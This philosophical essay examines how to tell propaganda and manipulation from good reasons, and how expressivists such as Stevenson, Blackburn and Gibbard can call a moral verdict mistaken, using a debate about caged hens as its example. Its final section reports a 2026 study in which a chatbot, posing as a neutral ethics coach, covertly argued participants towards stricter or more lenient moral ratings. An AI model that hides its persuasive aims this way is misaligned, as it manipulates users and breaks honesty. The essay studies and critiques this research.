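False beliefs are easier to test for, at least when they are about hens or medical treatments. But what the doctor said was true, and A's warning about the friends may be too. McKenna adds that a plain, factual style can be manipulative, as when a historian picks only the facts that flatter a hero. An honest campaigner who misreads a study of hens also spreads a false belief, but few people would call her a propagandist.

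The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a broader test in 1996. On his account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. An emotion falls short if it is inappropriate to the situation, and attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant. "Inappropriate" and "relevant" are normative terms, so the test depends on whose ideals we use. Noggle used the speaker's own. This keeps the test neutral, because we can find out that a speaker is stirring up a fear he thinks is groundless without judging the fear ourselves. But the test doesn't count a sincere fanatic as a manipulator, because he wants everyone to feel exactly as he thinks they should. Other philosophers use the correct ideals instead. Their version counts the fanatic as a manipulator, but we can apply it to him only if we have already decided that his ideals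 are wrong.

Another possible test is whether people would resent an influence if they knew about it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum similarly define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some manipulation, such as nagging and peer pressure, isn't hidden. The resentment test handles these cases better, since people often resent peer pressure even while they give in to it. But what people resent depends on what they have learned to resent. The woman whom a state broadcaster taught to despise outsiders might be grateful if she found out how carefully it had taught her. A bigot might be furious to learn that a pamphlet that convinced him was written by a member of a group he hates, even if it contained only good arguments. Deciding whether they would be *right* to resent the influence requires a moral judgment.

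Gorin's own proposal, quoted in the Encyclopedia, is that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". This explains a case that the other tests can't. A presidential candidate cares only about global warming, a concern few voters share. On everything else she adopts whatever policies the polls favour, argues for them well, and wins. Suppose those policies happen to be right. The voters had good reasons to support them, but she chose her arguments by looking at the polls and would have argued for other policies if those had been more popular.

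This test has counterexamples too. People dress up for job interviews, which tells the interviewer little about how they will behave at work, but it seems odd to call that manipulation. And if the broadcaster's staff believe everything they teach, they are not *deliberately* failing to track anything. Michael Klenk's version requires only that the speaker disregard whether a method reveals reasons to the audience. That would cover careless speakers, but it still depends on what we mean by "reasons". If we mean whatever the audience treats as reasons, we can identify them without a moral judgment, but the broadcaster's lessons track those very well, because earlier lessons taught the audience to treat them as reasons. If we mean good reasons, we already have to distinguish good reasons from bad ones to apply the test.

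The candidate's voters can object to how she treated them, but not to the reasons she gave them. She manipulated them without using propaganda, if propaganda means appeals that don't depend on good reasons.

Allen Wood argues that we should use words like "manipulation" to refer to objective facts, and offer those facts as our reasons for condemning manipulation. This seems sensible for particular faults, since people who disagree about hens can still agree that a speaker lied, hid a motive, or stirred up a fear he thought groundless. But a list of such faults won't define propaganda, because A's warning to the judge may involve none of them.

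### King's refrain

Under Stevenson's division of methods, Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream" is nonrational. Many people regard the 1963 speech as a model of how to talk about justice, so an account of propaganda that implied it was objectionable would be hard to defend.

In *Aesthetic Austerity in Persuasion*, Dow (2023) sets out an argument, which he traces back to the Stoics, that seems to condemn rhythm in speeches. Speakers should try to sway people only with good reasons, and a pleasing rhythm is not a good reason to accept a proposal, so speakers should not use rhythm to sway people. Dow accepts this, but he thinks they may still use rhythm and imagery to direct attention to good reasons. He discusses King's later speech, from April 1968, in which King presents himself as Moses looking over into the promised land. On Dow's reading, the imagery directs listeners' attention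 to King as a witness to the movement's prospects, and his credibility is what persuades them.

A similar reading suits the refrain of King's 1963 speech. In one sentence it introduces, King hopes that his four children will live in a nation that judges them by their character and not by the colour of their skin. A post from Wake Forest University (2014) calls this an appeal to emotion and, in a sense, also to logic. That seems right, because the sentence mentions a real injustice to particular children, and the repetition keeps listeners' attention on it.

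Most listeners must already have known that segregation existed before they heard the speech. Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, makes a similar point about the photographs of Aylan Kurdi, a three-year-old refugee who drowned in the Mediterranean in 2015. People already knew that refugee children were drowning, but the pictures shifted the European debate for a time. Kelters argues that relevant reasons, as people perceive them, ought to shape moral dispositions. By this standard, a photograph may properly change people's dispositions by making a known reason vivid, though "relevant" is again a normative term.

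But rhythm can direct attention to anything. A demagogue could use King's kind of repetition to call for a country without some minority, building each repetition around a crime that a member of that minority really committed. He too would be keeping his listeners' attention on something true. Dow would probably say that the demagogue distracts them from what matters. He criticizes a 2019 speech by Boris Johnson on those grounds, because its jokes comparing Parliament to a frozen laptop drew attention away from the fact that MPs were divided because the country was. But a segregationist in 1963 could have said that King's children were a distraction from the right of states to make their own laws. To answer him, we have to say that what segregation does to children matters more than that right, which is a moral judgment. Nearly everyone now makes that judgment without hesitation, and it would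 be strange to become less sure of it because no neutral test can establish it.

### Sinclair on what a moral reason is

If the difference between King and the demagogue lies in the reasons they draw attention to, an expressivist needs to explain what it is to call something a moral reason. Sinclair (2016), in *Reasons, inescapability and persuasion*, does this for reasons to act. Suppose a speaker says, "The hens' suffering is a moral reason for you to stop buying these eggs." On Sinclair's theory, she expresses two states of mind:

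1. the belief that the hens suffer;
2. moral approval of your being motivated, to some extent, by awareness of their suffering to stop buying the eggs.

She approves of a sensibility, much as in Blackburn's account. The stronger the motive she approves of, the stronger she thinks the reason is. If she also approves of your being moved by the low price to buy the eggs for a hungry family, she thinks there are reasons on both sides.

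Sinclair adds that the function of such statements is to co-ordinate people's attitudes and actions through moral discussion, largely by persuading people to be moved by the facts the statements mention. This function belongs to the practice as a whole, not to each speaker. Sinclair quotes Blackburn's comparison that we can't make the coins we spend worth whatever we think they are worth. So a debater who calls something a moral reason only to win has still made a claim about moral reasons, which others can dispute.

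Even if the point of a statement about moral reasons is to persuade, whether it is correct doesn't depend on whether it persuades anyone. Sinclair holds that moral reasons are inescapable, meaning that they apply to a person whether or not acting on them would serve any of that person's desires. If Anna has a glass of water and Brian is dying of thirst, she has a moral reason to give it to him even if she doesn't care about him. Sinclair explains this by what such statements are for. We use them to change what moves people, and we couldn't do that with Anna if it were correct to say she had a moral reason only when giving Brian the water would serve a desire she already had.

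A desire does not create a moral reason either. Sinclair does not discuss propaganda, but this point helps with move 2. If the friends' contempt matters to the judge only because she wants to keep her friends, it isn't a *moral* reason for her to reject the eggs, however strongly it affects her. A debater who calls it one has misunderstood what a moral reason is, and we can point this out without taking any view about hens. The same goes for bribes and threats. This objection does not work against a debater who claims that everyone ought to follow the opinions of admired people, whether or not they want to, because that claim satisfies inescapability as well as any claim about hens does.

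Sinclair also limits what the approval can be based on. Suppose a demon will pay Barbara ten dollars if the sight of green objects gives her a slight motive to pick them up. Her friends may approve of her being moved in this way, but they don't think that an object's being green is a reason to pick it up. Sinclair replies that the approval must be based on benefits that come from the sensibility's normal function, which is to fit people's actions to their situations. Barbara would get her money whether or not the sensibility served that function. The reward for winning a debate is rather like the demon's money. Someone who welcomed the judge's fear of her friends only because it would win the debate would not, just by welcoming it, consider it a moral reason. But following admired people may bring benefits through the sensibility's normal function, for instance by keeping a village peaceful,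 and people can disagree about whether peace of that kind is a benefit.

Under the theory, some successful persuasion can therefore count as illegitimate, but in most cases the critic has to judge whether it does. Sinclair distinguishes the rules people must follow to use a word competently from the standards they must meet for him to agree with them. Inescapability is a rule of competence, but which facts really are moral reasons is partly a matter for moral debate.

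Suppose propaganda persuades everyone in a country to turn strangers away because of their accents. The people have co-ordinated, so in one sense their talk of moral reasons has served its purpose. A critic can still refuse to approve of being moved by accents, which on Sinclair's theory is how she denies that an accent is a moral reason. She might add that moral practice, as Sinclair describes it, is supposed to let competing parties negotiate arrangements that benefit them all, and that the strangers didn't benefit. The people will reply that the strangers were never parties to the negotiation, and Sinclair's theory doesn't settle who counts as a party.

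### Two communities and no referee

Suppose that two communities have opposed higher-order norms. The first holds that moral views should depend on what happens to those affected, and that nobody should form one before hearing the other side. The second holds that moral views should come from the elders and that pity impairs judgment. Both communities watch a film shot inside a hen shed. The first calls it evidence, while the second calls it propaganda because it arouses pity and undermines the elders. The elders then declare the sheds acceptable. Their own community treats this as the best possible reason to accept the sheds, and the other calls it propaganda. Both communities believe the same things about hens, and neither contradicts itself.

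Expressivists can describe this dispute, but their theory does not determine which community is right. Gibbard would say that each community is expressing the norms it accepts, and Blackburn that each disapproves of the other's sensibility. Sinclair would say that each refuses to approve of being moved by what moves the other. A critic can fairly say that "propaganda" now looks like a name for whatever persuades one's opponents, which would vindicate much of MacIntyre's charge about manipulation.

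Part of this complaint goes too far, because expressivism does not imply that the two communities are equally right. That would be another value judgment, and neither community accepts it. Stevenson made the same point about the claim that all methods are equally good. Expressivism also does not imply that the communities will never agree. Some people in the second community may be unable to stop feeling the pity they felt during the film, or may catch the elders taking money from egg farmers, which their own norms condemn. But nothing like this might ever happen, and Stevenson accepted that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yale apparently denied him tenure over this conclusion in the 1940s, when the atrocities of the Second World War were a recent memory.

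### What moral facts would add

Realists, who believe in moral facts, also have to make a moral judgment here. They can say that the hens' suffering either is or is not a reason to condemn the sheds, whatever the communities think, and that one community is mistaken. But to say which one, a realist has to judge whether the suffering or the elders' word is relevant, which is what the communities disagree about. Both communities may already be realists, and the elders may even teach that they have a special gift for perceiving moral facts.

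Philosophical accounts of what makes something a reason don't remove the difficulty. Sinclair describes four views that treat reasons as part of the world. One holds that it is a basic normative fact that one thing is a reason for another. Another appeals to the value of what an action brings about, and a third to what rational agents would prefer. To apply any of these three to the sheds, we would have to decide whether the basic fact holds, how bad the suffering is, or whether a rational agent could be indifferent to it. The second community will answer each of these questions differently from us.

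The fourth view, inspired by Hume, bases a person's reasons on their desires. In its simplest version, people have reason to do whatever serves the desires they actually have. A psychologist could then find out who has which reasons without making a moral judgment. A serious drawback is that, on this view, a villager who wants only to please the elders has no reason to care about the hens, and propaganda that gives people new desires also gives them new reasons.

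A realist might answer that scientists also argue about which evidence is relevant, and nobody concludes from this that they have no facts to discover. Stevenson also compared ethics with science, but to show that ethics can do without such facts. He said that scientists can't compare their beliefs directly with the facts, as a painter might compare a portrait with the sitter. They accumulate reasons, as people do in ethics. He was right, but science has a check that ethics seems to lack. A community that trusts its elders about when to plant will eventually lose a harvest if they are wrong, and notice. If it also trusts them about how to treat hens, and they are wrong, the hens suffer, but nothing has gone wrong by the community's own standards.

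Realists do keep some advantages. If there is a moral fact about the sheds, one community's way of forming views has led it to that fact and the other's has not, and this difference between them doesn't depend on what anyone approves of. So realists have a plain explanation of why good reasons are better than propaganda, whereas an expressivist has to rely on some norm or sensibility to say so. (A quasi-realist will use the same words as the realist. Whether they can mean as much is the old dispute about Blackburn's project.)

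Realists may also give agreement more weight than expressivists do. If communities that had never met all came to condemn the sheds, a realist who thinks people can detect moral facts could take this as a sign that they had detected one. An expressivist would first look for something the communities had in common, such as a natural sympathy for animals in pain, and would then have to decide whether to trust it.

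Neither advantage helps much in picking out the propaganda in an actual debate. A designer who became a realist would describe what the judge was looking for differently, but would have no new way to check whether the judge had found it. The designer and an expressivist colleague would still have to ask whether the hens in the film were typical, whether the film left anything out, and whether suffering like that counts against the sheds. They could probably agree on all three answers, and the second community would dispute only the last.

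## How an expressivist can say that a debate verdict is mistaken

Suppose the judge in the debate about caged hens votes for B, who argued that there is nothing wrong with buying the eggs. A realist who disagrees can say that the verdict doesn't match the moral facts. An expressivist observer has no such facts to compare it with, but she can still call it mistaken. In doing so she is saying that buying the eggs is wrong, and she can say that sincerely if she disapproves of buying them.

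Expressivists have a much harder time explaining what the judge is doing if she says, "I think there's nothing wrong with buying these eggs, but I might be mistaken." She can't be disagreeing with her own present view. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, gives the example of someone who thinks eating meat is wrong. That person can say that everyone who agrees is right and everyone who disagrees is wrong, but this doesn't help them make sense of the possibility that they and their allies are wrong. People often admit this possibility, and a judge who couldn't would have little reason to listen to another argument.

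### Stevenson on reasons not yet considered

Stevenson took up the problem in 1968. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with the way people admit that they may be wrong about facts, by saying that many things they believe may not be so. The parallel admission in ethics is "Many things that meet with my approval may not be right." Stevenson thought that people who say this show that they are prepared to change their minds on further reflection. Their listeners can then hope for a two-way discussion rather than fear that the speaker wants disciples. People who make this admission allow that there may be reasons for or against their view that they haven't considered.

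Stevenson then raised an objection to his own account. A scientist seems to be like a realistic painter, who tries to depict objects faithfully and can get them wrong. If moral judgments express attitudes, people who make them seem more like abstract painters, who can paint any design they like and so seem to have no reason to admit that they are fallible. Stevenson answered that scientists aren't like realistic painters either, since they too have only reasons to go on. When scientists admit that they may be wrong, they are worrying that they have left out some reasons, and people have the same worry in ethics.

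This describes well how an open-minded judge talks, but Stevenson defines a reason so loosely that the warning about the judge's friends counts as one. She may know that she would give in if A mentioned their contempt. She then expects that a "reason" she hasn't yet heard would change her verdict, but she doesn't think the verdict is wrong. To admit that she might be wrong, she has to think there may be considerations that *ought* to change her mind. The Encyclopedia interprets Stevenson this way, and says that his brief remarks point towards a later proposal by Blackburn.

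### Blackburn's improving changes

In *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn lists some things he admires: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people lack some of these and have bad opinions as a result, and he says it would be "unpardonably smug" to think that this couldn't happen to him. So when he wonders whether one of his moral views is mistaken, he is wondering whether he would give it up if he were better informed, more imaginative, and so on. These are improving changes, meaning changes in a person's information or way of judging that the speaker counts as improvements. On this account, the judge who says she might be mistaken about the eggs worries that some improving change would lead her to give up her verdict.

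Blackburn's answer avoids the problem with Stevenson's. The judge doesn't count fear of her friends as an improvement in how she judges, so even if it would change her mind, that is no sign that she is wrong. Blackburn also doesn't need moral facts to explain the judge's doubt. She approves of certain ways of judging and believes they might lead her to a different verdict.

Her idea of an improvement may need improving too. Blackburn borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared inquirers to sailors repairing their ship at sea, able to inspect any plank but only while standing on others. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, pictures a hall of imaginary observers, in which the better informed stand further north and the more sensitive further east. Suppose he thinks that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was wrong. When he wonders whether he is mistaken,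 he is wondering whether Irene, the observer he most admires, disagrees. But Irene may think that someone else judges better than she does, and if he trusts her, he should trust that person too. The search may end with an observer who sees nothing in herself to improve. If it instead goes on for ever or runs in a circle, he would look for a view that the later observers all share.

A person's standards can change as she revises her views, so we need to know which standards determine whether a change is an improvement. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, distinguishes three possibilities: the standards she has now, those she would have at the end, and those she would have at the time of each change. He prefers the third, because a person whose view survives every series of changes that she would endorse at the time has no rational way to give it up.

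One disturbing result of this choice is that a patient debater could first persuade a judge to admire toughness a little more, then to see pity as a kind of confusion, and only then bring up the hens. She might approve of each step as she took it, even though the result would have appalled her earlier self. Bex-Priestley says he hopes that none of his ideals would lead him to become a consistent but horrible eccentric, but Blackburn's account doesn't rule that out.

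### Egan's argument

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argued that Blackburn's account makes quasi-realists smug after all. He calls a view stable if it would survive every change that the person who holds it would count as an improvement. A fundamental moral error is a view that is both stable and mistaken. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On Blackburn's account, a moral view of mine is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to give it up.
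2. If a view of mine is stable, no improving change would lead me to give it up.
3. So none of my stable views is mistaken.
4. Other people's stable views can be mistaken, because the changes they count as improvements may not be ones that I approve of.
5. So there is a kind of error that other people can make and I can't, and I know this without examining any of my views.
6. But it would be smug to think that I am special in this way.

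Bex-Priestley illustrates the fourth step with an "ideally coherent Caligula", a character he takes from Gibbard. This Caligula aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. His views are consistent, and nothing he would count as an improvement will change them. Most of us say without hesitation that he is wrong.

The woman whom a state broadcaster taught to despise outsiders may be in the same position. She is more troubling than Caligula, because it is natural to wonder whether we are like her. Someone might think, "Perhaps my upbringing gave me a wrong view about animals, along with standards that will never lead me to reject it." This seems intelligible, but if Egan is right, a quasi-realist can think this about anyone except herself.

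### Blackburn's reply

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that the believer would *regard* as improvements. A stable view of mine survives every change that I would regard as an improvement, but it might not survive every change that is one, since I might fail to recognize a real improvement. So I could have a stable view that is mistaken.

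Ridge agrees that Egan made this slip, and the distinction helps with some cases. Suppose the judge admires sensitivity but refuses to spend a week working in a hen shed because she thinks it would only make her sentimental. If the week would make her more sensitive in the sense she admires, she is falling short of her own standards without noticing, and she can suspect herself of that.

The distinction helps less if the judge's own standards are at fault. According to Bex-Priestley, Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn hadn't identified a coherent state of mind for someone who says, "My view is stable, but it might be mistaken." Expressivists think that calling a change an improvement expresses approval of it. So if the judge thinks a real improvement might overturn her view, she approves of that change. It is then an improvement by her own standards, which means she doubts that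 her view is stable.

Blackburn might answer that he never set out to say what moral error is. In a passage Gamester quotes, Blackburn says he is "not very forthcoming" when theorists ask for such an account, and that he explains only what it is to worry about being in error. This fits the rest of his philosophy, since he thinks whether a moral view is mistaken is a moral question. But Köhler's objection is about the worry, which Blackburn does claim to explain.

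### Ridge on "could" and "would"

Ridge tries to show that the worry is coherent. He is extremely confident that if he dropped his pen, it would fall, but he allows that he might drop it and it might not fall, because he hasn't ruled out a fairy who keeps it in the air. These thoughts are consistent because "would" concerns situations close to the actual one, while "might" concerns everything he hasn't ruled out. In the same way, the judge can be confident that her verdict would survive every improving change and still allow that it might not. Ridge gives the example of his own belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He may be unable to imagine evidence that would change his mind, but that could be a failure of imagination, and he knows of serious philosophers who argue that nothing is good at all.

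Ridge concedes that, if expressivism is true, a judge who is completely certain that no improving change could alter her verdict must think that she can't be mistaken. But he blames her certainty, which would be a fault whatever theory of ethics she held.

Ridge is right that judges shouldn't be so certain, but Gamester points out that Ridge has explained a slightly different thought from the one that was causing trouble. It makes sense to say that the pen would fall but might not, whereas it makes no sense to say that it might both fall and not fall. Similarly, Ridge can explain "My view is stable, and it might be mistaken", but he hasn't explained "It might be that my view is both stable and mistaken", because on his account my view is mistaken only in situations where it isn't stable. Someone who wonders whether she is like the broadcaster's audience is having this second thought.

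Bex-Priestley reaches the same conclusion in another way. Even a modest person can ask what would follow if one of her views were stable without her knowing it. He argues that an expressivist has to answer that the view would be true, which no realist would accept.

In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor proposes that someone who says "I believe that lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" is expressing moral uncertainty. This may avoid Egan's argument, because if the judge is unsure whether buying the eggs is wrong, she needn't be predicting how improvements would change her view. She could be unsure even while supposing that her view is stable.

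But then expressivists have to explain moral uncertainty, which is also difficult. Ridge, whose own reply relies on degrees of confidence, cites a challenge from the philosopher Michael Smith. Smith distinguishes how important we judge something to be, how robust the judgment is, and how certain we are of it, and argues that expressivists can't distinguish all three. For example, someone may be certain that a small lie is slightly wrong, but unsure whether caging hens is terribly wrong or not wrong at all. If strength of disapproval represents how wrong something is, it can't also represent how certain the person is. Ridge is cautiously optimistic that expressivists can solve this problem, but he assumes a solution rather than giving one.

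### Whether the smugness matters

Perhaps quasi-realists can accept that they are in some sense smug but deny that this does any harm. In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) treats smugness as a vice that people show in moral conversation. Its opposite is a craven lack of confidence, and a virtuous person avoids both. Lenman admits that he is "pretty smug" about his conviction that torture is wrong, but he doesn't think this is much of a fault. He does owe other people reciprocity, so he shouldn't demand that they be humbler or readier to change their minds than he is. A quasi-realist can meet that standard as well as anyone.

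Lenman adds that people who argue normally assume that their disagreement isn't fundamental, because otherwise arguing would have little point. He conjectures that among human beings this assumption is usually right, since even deep disagreements occur against a massive background of agreement. To find a clear exception, he imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs are strange and perhaps rather horrible. On whether they are wrong, he writes, "Not really, they are just very different." He thinks the point of morality is to settle conflicts among those who want to live together, and the Others have no part in that.

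Reciprocity seems the right standard for people, but AI debaters don't meet it, since they gain nothing by changing their own minds. Lenman's view of the Others is also hard to accept. Gamester asks what Lenman would say if the Others came to Earth. Even if they never come, they may keep animals that suffer as hens do. Blackburn's reason for saying that caging hens would still be wrong if everyone approved of it applies to the Others' cages too. A quasi-realist who won't call the Others wrong therefore gives up something Blackburn worked hard to keep.

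Lenman gets his modest view of moral objectivity from Gibbard, and describes how Gibbard defended it in 2011 against the philosopher Sharon Street. Street argued that evolution has greatly influenced what people value. If moral truths are independent of us, she said, then either evolution somehow guided us towards them, which she thinks is scientifically indefensible, or we have no reason to think our moral views are anywhere near right. Gibbard replied that a quasi-realist should imitate only a "tempered" realism. Tempered realists have standards for when to trust moral judgments, but don't fully treat those judgments as signs of independent facts.

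This exchange suggests that being able to say "I might be stably wrong" has a drawback. The more seriously we take the possibility that our best standards lead nowhere near the truth, the less reason we have to rely on them for anything, including criticizing propaganda.

In 2015, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons also denied that quasi-realists are objectionably smug. According to Gamester, they observe that many philosophers think it reasonable to stick with your own judgment when someone equally capable disagrees. But you should still allow that the other person could be right and you could be wrong, and Egan complains that a quasi-realist can't do this when both views are stable.

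Horgan and Timmons also argue that some thoughts about deep error belong to metaethics, and that quasi-realists need not account for them because they promised only to make sense of ordinary moral talk. Gamester similarly suggests that an expressivist can think that if expressivism is false and there are independent moral facts, then even her stable views may be wrong. That thought is coherent, but it doesn't seem to be what troubles people. For example, someone who fears that her upbringing has closed her mind about animals isn't wondering which theory of moral language is true.

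### Bex-Priestley and Gamester on living with the asymmetry

Bex-Priestley thinks Egan's argument succeeds and that expressivists should welcome the result. They could avoid that result by holding that everyone, including Caligula, would eventually reach the truth through changes they endorsed, or that Caligula's views are true for him. Bex-Priestley can't believe either, so he accepts that he is immune to fundamental error and that Caligula isn't. He still thinks any of his views might be wrong. He is committed only to thinking that he could correct a wrong view through changes he would count as improvements. He can't assume this about other people in advance, though he says he has never met anyone who seemed beyond correction.

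He even thinks expressivism has an advantage over realism. A realist has to explain why we have access to the moral facts and Caligula doesn't, whereas an expressivist can say that "we think it because we must", since she can't coherently regard herself as a hopeless inquirer.

The woman taught by the broadcaster could say the same if she became an expressivist. Bex-Priestley would reply that she lacks the features that make someone a decent moral inquirer, but she can say that about us too. His argument explains why people can't help trusting their own stable views, but it doesn't show that this trust is deserved.

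Gamester accepts part of this. If your outlook is less informed and less coherent than mine, I have a principled reason to think you may be open to an error that I am not. But if I find no such fault in your outlook, it would be arbitrary to favour mine. He therefore proposes an account of correctness that treats reasonable people alike.

Let W contain my present outlook and every outlook I could reach by a series of changes, each an improvement by the standards I would have at the time. W *favours* a judgment if every outlook in W either holds that judgment stably or can lead, by further improvements, to one that does. If a judgment were determinately correct if and only if W favoured it, I would be the measure of correctness. So Gamester adds V, the corresponding set for you, and requires that both W and V favour the judgment. He then extends the requirement to every outlook that successful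 inquiry would lead me to regard as reasonable. If W favours "Buying these eggs is wrong" and V favours the opposite, and our present outlooks are both reasonable, it is indeterminate whether buying them is wrong. He compares this to the question of exactly how hard a tap on the shoulder must be before it becomes impermissible.

This removes the smugness between people who regard each other as reasonable. In a debate, improvements in outlook might lead the same judge to condemn the eggs permanently if A spoke first, and to accept them permanently if B did. Gamester says that when inquiry can end either way, it settles the question no better than a coin toss. If the judge's outlook is reasonable, neither verdict would be determinately correct.

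One difficulty with the proposal is that it may make too many moral questions indeterminate. Gamester expects few disagreements between reasonable people to be fundamental, and suspects that people who think it permissible to eat meat always lack some information, sensitivity or coherence. If he is mistaken, he has to tell someone who objects to a hen shed that there is no determinate answer to whether the shed is wrong, because some reasonable person could never come to share the objection.

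The proposal also looks like a moral theory, on which caging hens is wrong if and only if suitably improved judges would condemn it. Bex-Priestley says that the best observers believe moral truths but do not make them true, and Gamester could say the same. But someone who condemns cages for what they do to hens may still wonder why a theory of correctness should mention judges.

On Gamester's account, I still can't suppose that every outlook I would ever come to regard as reasonable is stably wrong. He thinks this is an advantage, because taking that possibility seriously would undermine ordinary moral inquiry.

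None of these replies, except possibly Beddor's, allows an expressivist to think that a view she now holds might be both stable and wrong. This loss seems smaller than it first appears, because the restriction applies only to her present self. Bex-Priestley says he has to inspect his past and future selves as he would strangers. Ridge likewise says he would use his actual standards to criticize a more dogmatic version of himself. So before the debate, the judge can coherently think, "This may leave me with a wrong view and with standards that will never let me see that it is wrong." If the debate does that to her, she won't be able to think so afterwards, but she can ask someone else to check.

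### Three ways for the hens verdict to go wrong

A judge's verdict may be mistaken because she lacked a fact, because something moved her in a way we don't count as an improvement, or because her whole outlook is stably wrong. On Stevenson's, Gibbard's and Blackburn's accounts alike, an observer can describe all of these errors. The accounts differ more in what they allow the judge to say about herself.

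An expressivist can call a verdict mistaken when the judge was missing a relevant fact. Suppose she votes for B because she believes the hens are comfortable, when they actually suffer. An observer who knows this can say that she would have condemned the cages if she had known too. The judge can also allow that she may be making such a mistake. Stevenson would describe her as expecting that there may be a reason she hasn't considered. Gibbard would say that she hasn't ruled out every combination of facts and norms on which buying the eggs is wrong, and Blackburn would say that better information might change her view. Further debate is well suited to revealing this error because A gains by producing the missing fact. It may still fail if neither debater knows the fact, or if the judge can't tell A's true report from B's false denial.

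**A bad influence.** Now suppose she votes for A only because A warned her that her friends would despise a vote for B. An observer who opposes cages and one who sees nothing wrong with them will both think she reached her verdict badly, but the first will think the verdict is right and the second will think it is wrong. So a bad influence doesn't by itself make a verdict mistaken, and someone who discovers one still has to ask whether the verdict is right.

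Stevenson counted facts about how someone came to hold an attitude as reasons, so he can describe the judge's doubt about her verdict as the thought that she may have overlooked one such fact, that she was afraid. Gibbard can be more exact. On his view, her admission would be that she was in the grip of a norm she doesn't accept, or that she formed her view in a way her higher-order norms forbid. Blackburn suggests she can ask herself whether she would still condemn the cages if she stopped caring what her friends thought.

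Further debate may reveal this error, because B has a strong incentive to raise that question. But it also gives both sides more chances to influence her badly. For example, B might win her back by mentioning some other friends who would despise a vote for A.

**A stably wrong outlook.** Finally, suppose she believes that animal suffering doesn't matter at all, and nothing she would count as an improvement could change her mind. Most of us would say she is wrong, and all three theories allow us to say so. But she can't coherently think that her view is both stable and wrong. Stevenson's way of admitting fallibility doesn't help her, because no further reasons would change her mind in a way she approved of. Gibbard's appeal to higher-order norms doesn't help either, because hers support the view, and Blackburn's account leads back to Egan's argument. She can follow Ridge and doubt that her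 view is stable or, if Beddor's account works, follow him and simply be unsure that it is true.

Further debate can't show her this error by any means she would count as improving her view. If she approved of how an argument changed her mind, her view wasn't stable after all. If she didn't, she would regard the argument as manipulation, however good we thought it was. An observer who is sure she is wrong might be pleased to see the argument succeed, and would have to decide whether a better verdict was worth getting that way.

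The observer could run the same debate before judges with very different outlooks. If the judges all came to believe the same facts and still gave different verdicts, a missing fact would be a less likely explanation for their disagreement.

In practice, nobody can observe that a view is stable. A verdict that survives ten debates has been tested only against the arguments the debaters thought of using. Even if an attitude shift lasts for weeks, as some have in recent experiments, the person may never have undergone an improving change that would reverse it.

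## What experiments show about AI arguments that change moral attitudes

A moral verdict may change because of a good reason or because of something else. Experimenters usually record only the attitude shift, the difference between a person's moral rating or choice before and after hearing the arguments. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers measured such shifts in people who talked to AI systems or read their arguments. Others tested AI systems as debaters and judges on moral questions. Verdicts changed quite easily, but evidence that good reasons changed them is much harder to find.

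### Pushing people towards strictness or leniency

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating an act, each participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

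The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a side at random. Twenty-six of the participants who came back had encountered the chatbot in both roles, and their average ratings were as follows.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
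| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatted about neutral topics | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The same chatbot made the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant.

Letting the first rating decide which way the chatbot argues creates a problem called regression to the mean. A person's rating depends partly on a settled view and partly on chance, such as their mood or how they happened to picture the manager. Many of the high ratings will be ones that chance pushed up, so when the same people rate the same acts again, those ratings will tend to fall even without any persuasion. Low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason. Some ratings would therefore have moved the chatbot's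 way even if it had said nothing. The last row of the table can't rule this out, because it averages high and low starting ratings, which move in opposite directions and cancel out.

To address this problem, Teng and colleagues also split the neutral conversations by starting rating. Neither the high nor the low ratings had changed significantly immediately after those conversations, and the difference from the persuasive conversations was significant in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is reasonable evidence that the persuasive conversations caused the immediate shift.

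The evidence for a lasting shift is weaker. By the follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen significantly too, and the low ones had risen somewhat. The ratings that the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly where it had left them, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But we would see the same pattern if the neutral ratings were catching up. To measure how much of the chatbot's influence remained, we would need to compare the total change, from first rating to follow-up, with the change in neutral ratings that started equally high or low. Teng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

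The neutral condition also covered a different subject, so nobody in it spent five minutes thinking about the manager. In the persuasive condition, both high and low ratings moved towards the middle of the scale. A conversation with an open-minded friend who wasn't trying to persuade anyone might have had a similar effect.

The chatbot's instructions are better evidence than the ratings of whether it gave good reasons. The researchers told it to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and never to reveal which way it was pushing. To make people stricter, they told it to emphasize considerations such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties that come with a role. To make people more lenient, they told it to emphasize the motives of the person being judged, the pressure that person was under and whether the harm could be put right. Most of us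 accept norms that give weight to all of these, so the participants may well have been responding to good reasons.

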